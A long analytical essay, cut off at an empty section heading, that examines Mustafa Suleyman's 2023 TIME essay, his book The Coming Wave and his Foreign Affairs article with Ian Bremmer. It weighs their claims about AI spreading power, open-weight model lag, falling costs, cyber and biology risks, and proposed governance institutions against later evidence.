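# Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 TIME essay "How the AI Revolution Will Reshape the World"

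## What the essay says and where it came from

"How the AI Revolution Will Reshape the World" is a short essay by the British entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, published in TIME in September 2023. Suleyman argues that artificial intelligence (AI) will soon put cheap power into almost everyone's hands, that people now in comfortable positions are not ready for this, and that societies should begin work on what he calls containment. The essay accompanied a book, *The Coming Wave*, which covers most of its ideas at greater length.

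Suleyman had spent thirteen years building AI when he wrote the essay. *Everyone will have their own AI soon* (Herrick, 2023) reports that he left Oxford University to found a telephone counselling service, the Muslim Youth Helpline, and later worked on human rights for London's city government. In 2010 he founded the AI company DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Google bought it four years later for $650 million, and after a decade at DeepMind Suleyman became a Google vice president for AI products and policy. In 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi, and he was running it when the essay appeared. (Microsoft hired him in 2024 to lead its consumer AI division.) He therefore had a commercial stake in people believing that AI matters a great deal, and he concedes in the book that he is biased on this question.

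The essay was the second of three texts that came out within three weeks. *The AI power paradox* (2023), by Bremmer and Suleyman, appeared in the journal Foreign Affairs on 16 August 2023 and discusses how states and technology companies might govern AI together. Ian Bremmer is a political analyst who heads the consultancy Eurasia Group. Suleyman's website carries the full text of the TIME essay, dated 1 September. The book went on sale on 5 September, according to podcast notes on fyyd. Suleyman wrote it with Michael Bhaskar, a writer and publisher who had earlier spent two years as a writer in residence at DeepMind.

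### Waves and general-purpose technologies

All three texts treat AI as the latest in a series of technological waves. The Coming Wave's online *Glossary* defines a wave as the worldwide spread of a generation of technology based on a new general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy. Electricity is a standard example because it changed factories, communication and city life. In a blog post on *The Coming Wave*, Diana relays the book's fuller definition of a wave as a set of technologies that come together at around the same time, are based on one or several general-purpose technologies, and have large consequences for society. He also repeats a figure of twenty-four general-purpose technologies in all of human history, from what he calls a major study.

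Suleyman thinks two more, AI and synthetic biology, are now arriving together. Synthetic biology is the design of new organisms and the redesign of existing ones. Its practitioners can read genetic code, rewrite it and then, as Gardels puts it in *Containing AI In Open Societies*, "boot up life in the lab". Prices are falling in this field too. When Suleyman and Bhaskar wrote *The Coming Wave*, a benchtop machine that prints strands of DNA to order cost a few tens of thousands of dollars.

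### The argument, premise by premise

Suleyman wrote the essay as a piece of persuasion and did not number his steps. Laid out in order, they run as follows.

1. **Technologies spread as they get cheaper.** Fire, the wheel and electricity each began with a few precarious experiments, proved their value, became cheaper and better, and ended up as an ordinary part of life.
2. **The most powerful technologies of earlier eras needed great capital.** Only governments or a small rich elite could build a steam-powered factory, an aircraft carrier or a nuclear power plant.
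3. **AI acts as well as informs.** Computers and the internet broadcast information, whereas the new wave "is all about doing". Suleyman expects AI systems to carry out business strategies, design cancer drugs, and plan and run hospitals or invasions.
4. **The cost of AI is falling fast.** Computing that was impossible a few years earlier, or that would have cost tens of millions of dollars, is now widespread, and developers release the most powerful systems as open source within months.
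5. **Nearly everyone will therefore gain power, within a few years.** Power here means "the ability to accomplish goals". It will reach large companies and start-ups, established parties and insurgents, and the "lone wolf with an ax to grind".
6. **Established professionals are the most exposed.** Doctors, lawyers, accountants and business executives have the most to lose, because they rely on existing forms of capital, expertise and authority.
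7. **Pessimism aversion hides this from them.** Most of the professionals Suleyman talks to are, he reports, "incredibly blasé".
8. **Preparation for containment must start now.**

Suleyman's conclusion that everyone will gain power depends on AI being both cheap and able to act. In September 2023, millions of people used cheap chatbots, but no AI system could run a hospital. Suleyman blurs this difference in the essay. The same sentences about retirement parties, hospitals and invasions appear almost word for word in Bhaskar and Suleyman's summary of *The Coming Wave* for the Next Big Idea Club, but there they describe "artificial capable intelligence", their term for AI that can achieve a wide range of goals on its own but falls short of full human generality. They expected it in two to five years and proposed testing for it by asking an AI to go and make a million dollars on the internet.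 Suleyman leaves both the term and the forecast out of the TIME essay. His argument therefore relies on the unstated premise that systems able to act will become cheap about as quickly as chatbots did.

Suleyman's timing also varies from text to text. In the essay, he expects the whole reshuffling of power to happen "within the space of a few years". In the book, he expects human-level performance across a very wide range of tasks within three years. But that autumn, in *Policymakers need a plan to contain AI or risk dire consequences*, an article for British politicians, he wrote that the cost of power would fall over "the next couple of decades" and that AI and synthetic biology would take a decade or so to mature. He predicts the same direction of change in all three, but a profession with twenty years to adapt is in a very different position from one with three, and much of the essay's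 urgency comes from the shorter timescale.

### What Suleyman left for the book

The essay mentions synthetic biology only twice, in passing, although Suleyman and Bhaskar's book *The Coming Wave* presents it as half of the wave. Chapter 5 of the book covers synthetic biology in thirteen pages, compared with twenty-eight for the chapter on AI. Reviewers disagree about whether that is enough. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), reviewing the book for the military journal Joint Force Quarterly, thought that a lay reader would come away with a sense of the state of the art in both fields. Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, reviewing it for Air University, found that it lacked a detailed discussion of synthetic biology.

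The essay never uses the term "nation-state". It mentions states only among the winners and losers, as AI strengthens some and weakens others. Chapters 9 to 11 of the book examine what this does to the state's side of its bargain with citizens, who accept its monopoly on force in return for order and public services. The omission changes the argument, because the essay presents doctors and lawyers as the people with most to lose, while the book argues that the wave also threatens the nation-state, which Suleyman and Bhaskar regard as the most important actor in containing technology.

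The essay defines containment in one clause, as "a comprehensive program of managing these tools", and proposes no measures for it. The book defines it more strictly, as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and potentially even close down technologies. In chapter 13 Suleyman argues that containment must be possible, and in chapter 14 he sets out ten steps towards it. He asks TIME readers to start preparing for containment without telling them that he is unsure it can be done. In the book, he admits at the end of the first chapter, "Containment Is Not Possible", that containment looks impossible on the face of it and yet has to be achieved.

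### Is the wave picture too simple?

In *AI's Wave* (2024), a review of the book for the journal Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs grant that the wave metaphor has "emotional resonance" but say that professional historians of technology would find it simplistic. They do not develop the criticism, but they do indicate the problem with the metaphor. If history is a succession of waves, people can ride them or go under, and anyone who tries to restrict a technology is fighting the tide. Worley similarly thinks Suleyman passes too quickly over the possibility that societies adapt to a technology bit by bit and end up in different places.

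Suleyman's own wording strengthens the historians' case. In the book, he and Bhaskar describe a "seemingly immutable law" by which almost every foundational technology becomes cheaper and easier to use and finally spreads everywhere. But people call a technology foundational largely because it spread, so a survey of foundational technologies will find proliferation regardless of what happened to other technologies. The essay's second premise is also hard to reconcile with the law. Aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants have existed for generations and still belong to governments and large companies, so a technology can evidently be powerful and in demand yet stay expensive.

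Most of the argument doesn't need the law. The spread of power depends on whether AI in particular is getting cheaper, and there is direct evidence that it is. Bremmer and Suleyman, for example, cite free models that matched the three-year-old GPT-3 at less than one-sixtieth of its size. Software, unlike an aircraft carrier, costs almost nothing to copy. Khooshabeh and Underwood read the book roughly this way, naming falling costs as a driver of its thesis. Suleyman also can't rely heavily on precedent, because he closes the essay by calling the present situation "genuinely unprecedented".

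The wave metaphor matters to the argument in one place, the claim that proliferation is the default and containment is therefore so difficult. The historians' objection is important here because cases in which people slowed or steered a technology are evidence of what containment could achieve, and picturing history as one wave after another makes them easy to miss. Suleyman and Bhaskar do look for such cases in the first part of the book, but they find mostly failures, including the Ottoman Empire's attempt to hold back the printing press.

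### Pessimism aversion and reasonable doubt

Suleyman traces the idea of pessimism aversion to two meetings, which he describes in the book's first chapter. At the first, a few years after DeepMind's founding, he told roughly a dozen technology founders and executives that AI might destroy privacy, arm hackers and put large numbers of people out of work. His last slide was a still from *The Simpsons* of townspeople with clubs and torches. The audience was unmoved. They asked why economic indicators showed no sign of this, and said that AI would create new demand and therefore new jobs.

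The second meeting was a university seminar on technology risks, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. A professor with more than two decades of experience argued that, with cheap DNA synthesis, a single person probably already had the capacity to kill a billion people. The listeners were uncomfortable and objected that the diseases must be hard to make, or that somebody could secure the hardware. Then everyone, including Suleyman, went out for dinner and chatted as normal.

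Suleyman treats these as two instances of one reaction, but only the seminar looks much like aversion. The guests there mostly voiced hopes, at least as he tells it, and their behaviour over dinner did not fit what they had just heard. The executives gave reasons that an economist could check, since if AI is displacing workers, the effect should eventually appear in employment figures.

His definitions do not separate the cases either. In the essay, pessimism aversion is a tendency to look away from sweeping technological change and what it means. The glossary defines it as a tendency, strongest among elites, to "ignore, downplay, or reject narratives they see as overly negative", and as a variant of optimism bias, the habit of expecting things to turn out better than the evidence warrants. That wording covers anyone who studies a gloomy forecast carefully and rejects it. Elsewhere in the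 first chapter he defines the trap more narrowly, as "misguided analysis" that comes from fear of dark possibilities. This excludes the careful doubter, but a reader can apply it only by already knowing that the doubter's analysis is misguided, so the diagnosis cannot also be evidence that the forecast is right.

Suleyman lists the objections himself: that change is more incremental than he thinks, that this is another turn of the hype cycle, that societies cope well with crises, and that history is full of doomsayers who were wrong. Right after this list in the first chapter, he says that pessimism aversion is an emotional response, which describes the objectors but doesn't answer their objections. However, he also writes that he would like nothing more than for someone to prove him wrong about containment.

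People may doubt or ignore the forecast for reasons other than fear. The Society of Professional Economists' review of *The Coming Wave* notes that general-purpose technologies may take many years to show their wider productive potential. A review of the book on LessWrong, a forum where AI is a constant topic, predicts that many readers will expect hype and so will not look closely. Those readers would be ignoring the forecast because they had heard too many earlier promises. The professionals in the essay also know their own work, so a doctor's calm about AI may reflect both complacency and knowledge of what doctors do all day. Suleyman's evidence is his impression of the people he talks to, which is not enough to distinguish between the two.

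Suleyman's later forecasts show the difficulty of attributing doubts about AI's effects to pessimism aversion. In January 2024, four months after the essay, Fortune (2024) reported him as saying that AI had perhaps reached "a kind of peak hype" and that its full effects, including job losses, were probably years away. In February 2026, he said AI could automate all white-collar work within 18 months, according to *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026). By June, *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) reported him as saying that AI would automate mundane tasks but would not take white-collar jobs within the next 18 months. An accountant who dismissed the February forecast would have more or less agreed with Suleyman four months later.

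Mitcham and Fuchs doubt that any country or international body could detect and stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and they ask whether Suleyman's hopes for containment are themselves a case of "pessimism aversion," a term he coined. Because the charge can be made against Suleyman as easily as against readers who aren't worried about AI, it does little to settle their disagreement.

The idea is more plausible for a group Suleyman describes in the book, people who "nod along without actually taking any action". They accept the forecast, so doubt cannot explain their inaction. Fear is one possible explanation, but some may see nothing useful they could do, and others may be paid to carry on.

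It helps to ask people who reject the forecast what would change their minds. An ordinary skeptic can name a figure or a date that would persuade them, and changes their mind when it arrives. Someone who finds a new reason for calm each time the old one fails is probably avoiding the issue. A few conversations in 2023 could not have told the two apart, because that takes years of observation.

Suleyman may not need the diagnosis. He writes in the book that cyberattacks, automated wars and engineered pandemics may each be unlikely, but that "even a slim chance" of such outcomes calls for urgent attention. A lawyer who thinks the forecast is probably wrong can accept that reasoning and support preparation anyway. The reasoning gives less support to the essay's claim about professionals, because a lawyer's loss of standing is not a catastrophe on that scale. To support that claim, Suleyman has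 to show that the forecast is likely to be right.

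## Whether cheap AI gives power to everyone

Suleyman's essay predicts that power will reach "anyone who wants it". For example, he says AI will make it easier to build an airline and also easier to ground its entire fleet. His prediction combines two claims, that more people will be able to do more and that power will shift from some people to others. His book with Bhaskar adds a third, that attackers will gain more than defenders, and warns near the start that the wave threatens to empower "a diverse array of bad actors". In the airline example, more people can do both things, but it doesn't follow that power will shift between people or that attackers will gain more than defenders.

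If AI could do the route planning, legal paperwork and marketing for a new airline at a hundredth of the old cost, more people could try to start one. But an established airline would have the same software, along with aircraft, landing slots and customers. Both companies could do more than before, and the newcomer might still fail to win a single route. Power in Suleyman's sense depends on the goal, and only some goals are competitive. Cheap AI can help everyone plan a better holiday, but it changes who wins a market only if it helps some competitors more than others.

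A hacker trying to ground an airline's fleet can use AI to look for a flaw in its scheduling system, and the airline's engineers can use AI to find and fix the same flaw. The outcome depends on who finds it first and how quickly the engineers fix it. If hackers usually win, the airline's owner has lost power despite having better tools than ever. So if attackers have a large enough advantage, not everyone gains power.

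### The four features

In The Coming Wave, Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that four features make this wave unusually hard to contain: hyper-evolution, asymmetry, omni-use and autonomy.

An omni-use technology serves a very wide range of purposes, including harmful ones. Bremmer and Suleyman point out that the systems that drive cars can also drive tanks. An autonomous technology can pursue a goal with little human oversight. Neither feature favours any particular user, and both support the claim that more people can do more, since a general tool helps with whatever its user wants and an autonomous one supplies skill and labour that the user lacks.

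Hyper-evolution means that the technology improves too quickly for institutions to keep up. Bremmer and Suleyman cite the computation used to train the most powerful models, which had grown tenfold every year for a decade. This rapid improvement supports the essay's short timescale, but it only indirectly affects who gains. It favors whoever adapts fastest, which could be a start-up or a bank with a large technology budget.

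Asymmetry means that individuals and small groups can have an effect out of proportion to their resources. It is the only feature that directly supports a shift of power, and *Four features of the coming wave that make containment challenging*, a set of reader's notes on the book, describes it as a massive shift from defence to offence. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the book's example is a band of Ukrainian engineers, drone hobbyists and soldiers who in 2022 fitted drones with small explosives and forced a Russian army to retreat. This is good evidence that cheap technology can help a small group against a large army, but weaker evidence that attackers gain most, because the Ukrainians were defending against an invasion. Researchers can test before release whether a model is general or autonomous, but they can learn whether its effects are asymmetric only by seeing what happens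 when both sides have it.

### How quickly the best AI spreads

Suleyman gave two different estimates, about two weeks apart, of how quickly new technology becomes open source. In Foreign Affairs, he and Bremmer expected open-source versions of future language models two or three years after leading labs had spent hundreds of millions of dollars developing them. In TIME, he wrote that the most powerful technologies are "open-sourced in months".

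Several groups have since measured how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail the best proprietary ones. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between its release and the earlier date when a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind by this measure, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Amazon Ergo 175 days. The research organisation Epoch AI similarly compares models using its own index of general capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measure the gap in hacking alone.

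| Source | Date | Ability | Lag of leading open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Task length | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months (best US model: 6) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

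The essay's estimate of "months" was right, and the Foreign Affairs estimate was too slow, even for models small enough to run at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models which fit on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

However, "open-sourced" is misleading. The top four models in Mozilla's September ranking were all closed. Within months, a different company usually releases an open-weight model with a similar score, but it may not match the closed model on longer work. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a four-month-old closed model on short hacking tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it matched only one that was nearly seven months old. Three months is also a long time at the current rate of progress. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight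 model in Raschka's comparison scored 337 and the best proprietary model scored 368.

Prices have fallen quickly as well. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected prices and benchmark results from April 2024 to November 2025. They kept the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(performance) + β₂ · t + ε

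Here price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, t is time and ε is the error. The logit transformation suits scores that range from 0% to 100%. The coefficient β₂ gives the rate at which price changes while performance stays the same. The price of a given level of performance was estimated to have fallen by a factor of five to ten each year, though there was much less data for software engineering than for science and mathematics.

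An earlier estimate by Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Gundlach and colleagues think their figures are lower partly because they count the full cost of finishing a benchmark. Newer models often cost less per token (a short piece of text) but generate many more tokens while reasoning.

If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, a job that costs $100 today would cost $10 to $20 next year. This strongly supports the claim that more people will be able to do more. But Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running frontier models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. People who need the best AI therefore pay more, even though last year's AI keeps getting cheaper.

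### Does AI concentrate power instead?

Some people expected the opposite of what Suleyman predicted. Three months before his essay, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) argued that large models were concentrating power in the technology companies that could afford the hardware to train them. It asked whether AI would end up in a few hands, like nuclear weapons, or in nearly everyone's, like smartphones.

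CNAS was right about the cost. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Suleyman's contrast between AI and the costly technologies of earlier eras holds for using AI, but building a frontier model is now very expensive, as building an aircraft carrier is.

The strongest models also don't always reach the public. In *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, a June 2026 podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, the writer Sebastian Mallaby recalls that for quite a long time almost nobody could use Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. If so, the public is further behind the labs than the table shows.

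The book predicts that power will spread and concentrate at the same time. Worley reports that it expects power to shift towards small states and nonstate actors, but also to consolidate in corporations on the model of the East India Company. Gardels likewise argues that both "centralized giants and distributed tribes" need checks and balances. In Foreign Affairs, Bremmer and Suleyman instead write that either a few firms may keep their advantage or many smaller ones may overtake them.

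Power can spread and concentrate at the same time, but the prediction is hard to test unless it specifies which kinds of power will do which. The figures on lag and price suggest a way to separate them. Some abilities, such as translating a letter or planning a budget, remain useful when everybody has them, and these reach the public within months. Others, such as finding a software flaw before its owner does or patenting a drug, are valuable mainly to whoever gets there first. Those favour whoever has the newest model and the money to run it for a long time. The essay's "lone wolf" does gain power, but a giant corporation may gain more where a lead of a few months decides the outcome.

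### Attackers and defenders online

AISI describes the gap in hacking ability between closed and open models as preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix security flaws before similarly capable models become available without safeguards. Some concentration of power in the leading labs therefore helps defenders, provided the labs give them access.

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. This clearly helps attackers, but it depends on the delay between publishing a fix and sending it to users, which developers can shorten.

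So far there is little sign of wider harm to the public. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. But a poll of individuals could easily miss an attack on an airline, and the September poll came before the release of the two open-weight models that Raschka found had caught up with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a closed model from June. AISI's simulated networks lack active defenders, so they may be easier to attack than a well-protected company.

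### The hard case of synthetic biology

The book's most frightening scenario combines AI with synthetic biology. *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review* (Shapiro, 2023), published in the Guardian, outlines how malicious actors could engineer a virus that spreads less easily than chickenpox but kills about half of the people it infects, causing more than a billion deaths within months. If attackers have a lasting advantage in any field, it is probably this one, because one success could start a pandemic and defenders would have to protect whole populations. But biology also requires physical work, and someone who can look up a procedure may not be able to carry it out.

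*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how much AI helps with that work. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that model viral reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

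Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the other group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

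The trouble was partly that the models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the DNA assembly task. Manual skills are also hard to learn from text, which probably contributed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial gives some evidence against the idea that mid-2025 chatbots let almost anyone do advanced biology, but it can't rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the actual rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder. But the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues point to newer systems built for biology, such as Biomni Lab, that make far fewer errors in sequence analysis,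 and they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

Hong and colleagues' trial measured how much AI helps an average novice, but the book's scenario requires only one successful attacker, who might be a trained biologist. Even modest help could matter more to someone who already has the manual skills.

### Shapiro's two objections

Shapiro, a professor of law and philosophy at Yale, doubts the forecast for two reasons. The first is that progress may stall, as it did in earlier AI "winters", long periods when early promise faded and funding dried up. He thinks Suleyman disregards the possibility of another one.

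No new AI winter has come in the past three years, and anyone who relied on one for time to adapt has so far lost those years. The original GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores 158, a difference about four times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI reports that two models in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. Progress could still slow, particularly if spending stops growing, since Gundlach and colleagues found that roughly half of the progress on one difficult science benchmark came with higher spending on running the models.

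Shapiro's second objection is that law and custom will slow the most disturbing uses. His example is a Chinese scientist who revealed in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls. The scientist received a three-year prison sentence and universal condemnation, and Shapiro knew of no similar case since.

This objection has held up better, at least for organisations. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Mallaby expects internal politics, liability and the need for customers' consent to slow AI adoption. He also describes how the US government restricted Mythos, allowed a broader release and then told Anthropic to withdraw it. Yet open-weight models have stayed only months behind the frontier. The gene-editing case is also a poor guide to private use of those models, because the scientist announced what he had done, while someone who runs a downloaded model at home need not tell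 anyone.

### Doctors, lawyers and accountants

Slow adoption matters for the essay's claim that established professionals are the most exposed. Suleyman could mean that AI will be able to do much of their work, or that they will lose income and standing. The second does not follow from the first. A client who can get a sound contract from a chatbot may stop paying a lawyer, but a lawyer who can draft ten contracts with AI in the time one used to take may charge less and find more clients. The result depends on how much extra legal work people want at the lower price, and who has to approve the work and accept liability for mistakes.

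The biology trial gives a reason to think experts could do well, at least for a while. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, while experts can judge a model's answers and use them. If the same is true in medicine and law, AI will help doctors and lawyers more than it helps their patients and clients as long as its answers need expert checking. That advantage will shrink as the models make fewer mistakes.

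Highly trained people can change how they work quickly. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. A mathematician who was "blasé" about AI in the spring might have had reason to reconsider by the autumn. But mathematicians don't need a client's permission to try a new tool, and these figures measure use, not lost jobs or lower pay.

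Suleyman's claim is about losses, so the relevant evidence is how hiring, pay and fees in medicine, law and accounting compare with those in occupations that AI affects less. It is unclear when to look for these losses, because the essay's timeframe is a few years, but Bremmer and Suleyman set their scenario of mass white-collar job losses in 2035.

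## What AI does to the power of governments

Suleyman makes a single prediction about governments in the TIME essay, that AI will "supercharge the power of some states, erode that of others". He does not say which states. Later that month, at a public event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Series on Emerging Technology, U.S. Foreign Policy, and World Order*, he said that AI was more likely to destabilise open societies and entrench authoritarian regimes. Bremmer agreed, except about democracies whose institutions work well.

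Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University who shared the stage with them, was less certain. She expected autocrats to use AI for surveillance and censorship, but she thought chatbots were a poor fit for a government trying to control information, because users can easily get them to say forbidden things. Suleyman answered that models become easier to control as they grow. He has been closer to right on this point, since Chinese companies such as Z.ai now publish some of the strongest open-weight models despite having to censor them.

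### The grand bargain

In The Coming Wave, Suleyman and Bhaskar describe a "grand bargain" in which the state gets a monopoly on force in exchange for providing order and public services. According to the book's glossary, citizens also expect the state to use new technologies while keeping their harmful side effects small. A government that lost control of AI would therefore break the bargain even if its police and hospitals kept working.

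Suleyman and Bhaskar use the term "fragility amplifiers" for effects of AI and synthetic biology that would further weaken already fragile states. Their examples include cyberattacks, misinformation and job losses, and chapter 10 of the book describes WannaCry, the malicious software that disrupted British hospitals in 2017. These would strain the bargain between the state and its citizens in different ways. A successful attack makes the state look unable to keep order, while mass unemployment cuts tax revenue just as more people need support. But states have survived such shocks before, and Britain's health service recovered from WannaCry. The argument depends on several shocks happening at once in countries already short of money and trust.

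Suleyman and Bhaskar see two bad outcomes. In one, runaway development ends in catastrophe. In the other, a surveillance state eliminates the risk but also much of its citizens' freedom. They think that going without the technology could also lead to disaster. They hope for a "narrow path" between openness and closure.

This dilemma gets worse as more people gain access to powerful AI. If only a few companies can build dangerous systems, a government can inspect those companies and leave everyone else alone. But if anybody with a home computer can do serious harm, inspecting companies is not enough, and the choice starts to look like one between watching the whole population and accepting the risk.

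Gardels adds that the technology open societies need to control also weakens the authority of anyone who might control it. He argues that digital media already carry information between private spaces without creating a public sphere, so citizens lack common ground for debating AI rules. He concludes that democracies must renovate their institutions before anything else. That would take a long time, but Suleyman expects AI to reshuffle power within a few years.

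Khooshabeh and Underwood doubt that a stronger nation-state is the right remedy. They argue that no single country could contain a technology that nearly anyone can use, so states would have to give up some sovereignty to cooperate. They overstate how far Suleyman relies on states acting alone, since the book also calls for treaties and new global institutions. He had also set out an international plan with Bremmer a few weeks before the book appeared.

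### The paradox and the technopolar order

"The AI Power Paradox" builds on Bremmer's (2021) "technopolar" idea, from *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order*, that big technology companies had become geopolitical actors. He later gave Elon Musk's role in Ukraine as an example in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*. Musk's company SpaceX supplied the satellite internet that kept the country online after Russia invaded in 2022. Months later, Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, and he refused.

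Bremmer and Suleyman's paradox is that AI creates problems for policymakers and, because it improves so quickly, also makes those problems progressively harder to solve. One reason is that AI changes too fast for governments to take the decade or more that the European Union needed to regulate earlier digital technologies. Another is that AI shifts power while governments are still deciding what to do. A handful of companies decide what models can do and who may use them, and only those companies understand most of what they are building. The US and China each fear falling behind the other more than they fear the technology, so neither wants to slow down.

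This is a feedback loop more than a paradox, and governments could break it by making rules that are quick to update or by getting their own access to the models. Bremmer and Suleyman propose both. They call their approach technoprudentialism, after the macroprudential work of bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, which try to protect the whole financial system without holding back economic growth. They want AI governance to follow five principles:

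- **Precautionary:** Governments should prevent the worst harms before they happen, and developers should have to show that a system is safe above some reasonable threshold.
- **Agile:** Rules should change as AI does.
- **Inclusive:** Technology companies should attend international summits and sign any agreements on AI. Scientists, trade unions and civil society groups should take part too, but states should keep a final veto.
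- **Impermeable:** The rules should cover every country and the whole supply chain, from chip factories to users. Joining should be easy and leaving should be costly.
- **Targeted:** Regulators should use different tools for different risks, and they need direct access to the most important models to choose well.

Impermeability is the most demanding of the five principles. Bremmer and Suleyman think a single "breakout" model from the worst-governed country could cause untold damage. If so, one government that stays out can defeat the system. Climate policy is different, because a country that cuts its carbon emissions helps even if its neighbour does nothing. They say governments should face a penalty for leaving but do not name one.

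### Three new institutions

Bremmer and Suleyman first propose a global scientific body that would assess the state of AI and its risks. Their model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives climate negotiators a shared set of facts. At the Council on Foreign Relations event, Bremmer said that countries are much more likely to agree on rules once they agree on the problem, but that the panel would not decide what governments do.

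They also want the US and China to agree on limits that a third party would police, using methods from arms control to monitor chips and data centres, even though they consider the comparison with nuclear weapons out of date. They admit that control over chips does little to stop a finished model from spreading, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Monitoring could slow the creation of new models but could not remove existing ones from circulation. It would also require trust, and at the event Suleyman described the existing US restrictions on chip sales to China as "a declaration of economic war". He still thought the restrictions could help persuade China to negotiate. Toner worried that part of them gave companies everywhere a reason to remove American technology from their supply chains, which would make chips less useful as leverage.

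The last institution is a Geotechnology Stability Board, which would respond to crises and take responsibility for open-source AI. If somebody uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so. Bremmer and Suleyman accept that this means some online censorship. They base the board on the Financial Stability Board, whose recommendations do not legally bind governments, so the new board would need much more power. It would also struggle to act fast enough, because deleting an upload does not remove copies that people have already saved. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves say that Meta's Llama-1 leaked within days of its debut.

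A shorter version of their argument, F&D's *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), keeps the five principles but leaves out all three institutions.

### How the two texts compare

| Question | TIME essay | Foreign Affairs article |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains power? | Nearly everyone, and some states | A handful of companies for the next few years, and perhaps many smaller ones later |
| Who loses it? | Established professionals, and some states | Governments, especially outside China |
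| What is the danger? | A sudden reshuffling of power catches societies unprepared | Governments lose the ability to make rules, and one dangerous model escapes |
| What should people do? | Start preparing for containment | Adopt five principles and create at least three institutions |

The texts seem to disagree about whether AI gives power to everyone or to a few companies. Distinguishing between using AI and controlling it resolves much of this disagreement, because millions of people can gain the use of AI while a few companies keep control of it. A pensioner with a chatbot can do more than before, but the company that runs the chatbot decides which requests it will refuse and can withdraw it at any time.

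In the essay, Suleyman predicts that models will be openly released within months, and a company cannot withdraw a model that people have downloaded. If he is right, companies control each generation of AI only briefly, and a treaty signed by the leading companies would soon not cover most of the people using equally capable models. In Foreign Affairs, however, he and Bremmer expect a few companies to determine AI's path for years. Their case for bringing those companies into negotiations is strongest if that forecast is right.

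Suleyman also worried about the longer-term effects of open release. In a September 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he warned that open-sourcing every new generation of frontier models would give "state-like powers" to small groups and perhaps to individuals. He stressed that he meant future models. The essay and the Foreign Affairs article are therefore compatible if they describe different periods, one in which companies control AI and a later one in which many more people do. But the essay puts the later period only a few years away, which would leave very little time to build the institutions the Foreign Affairs article proposes.

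### Objections to the plan

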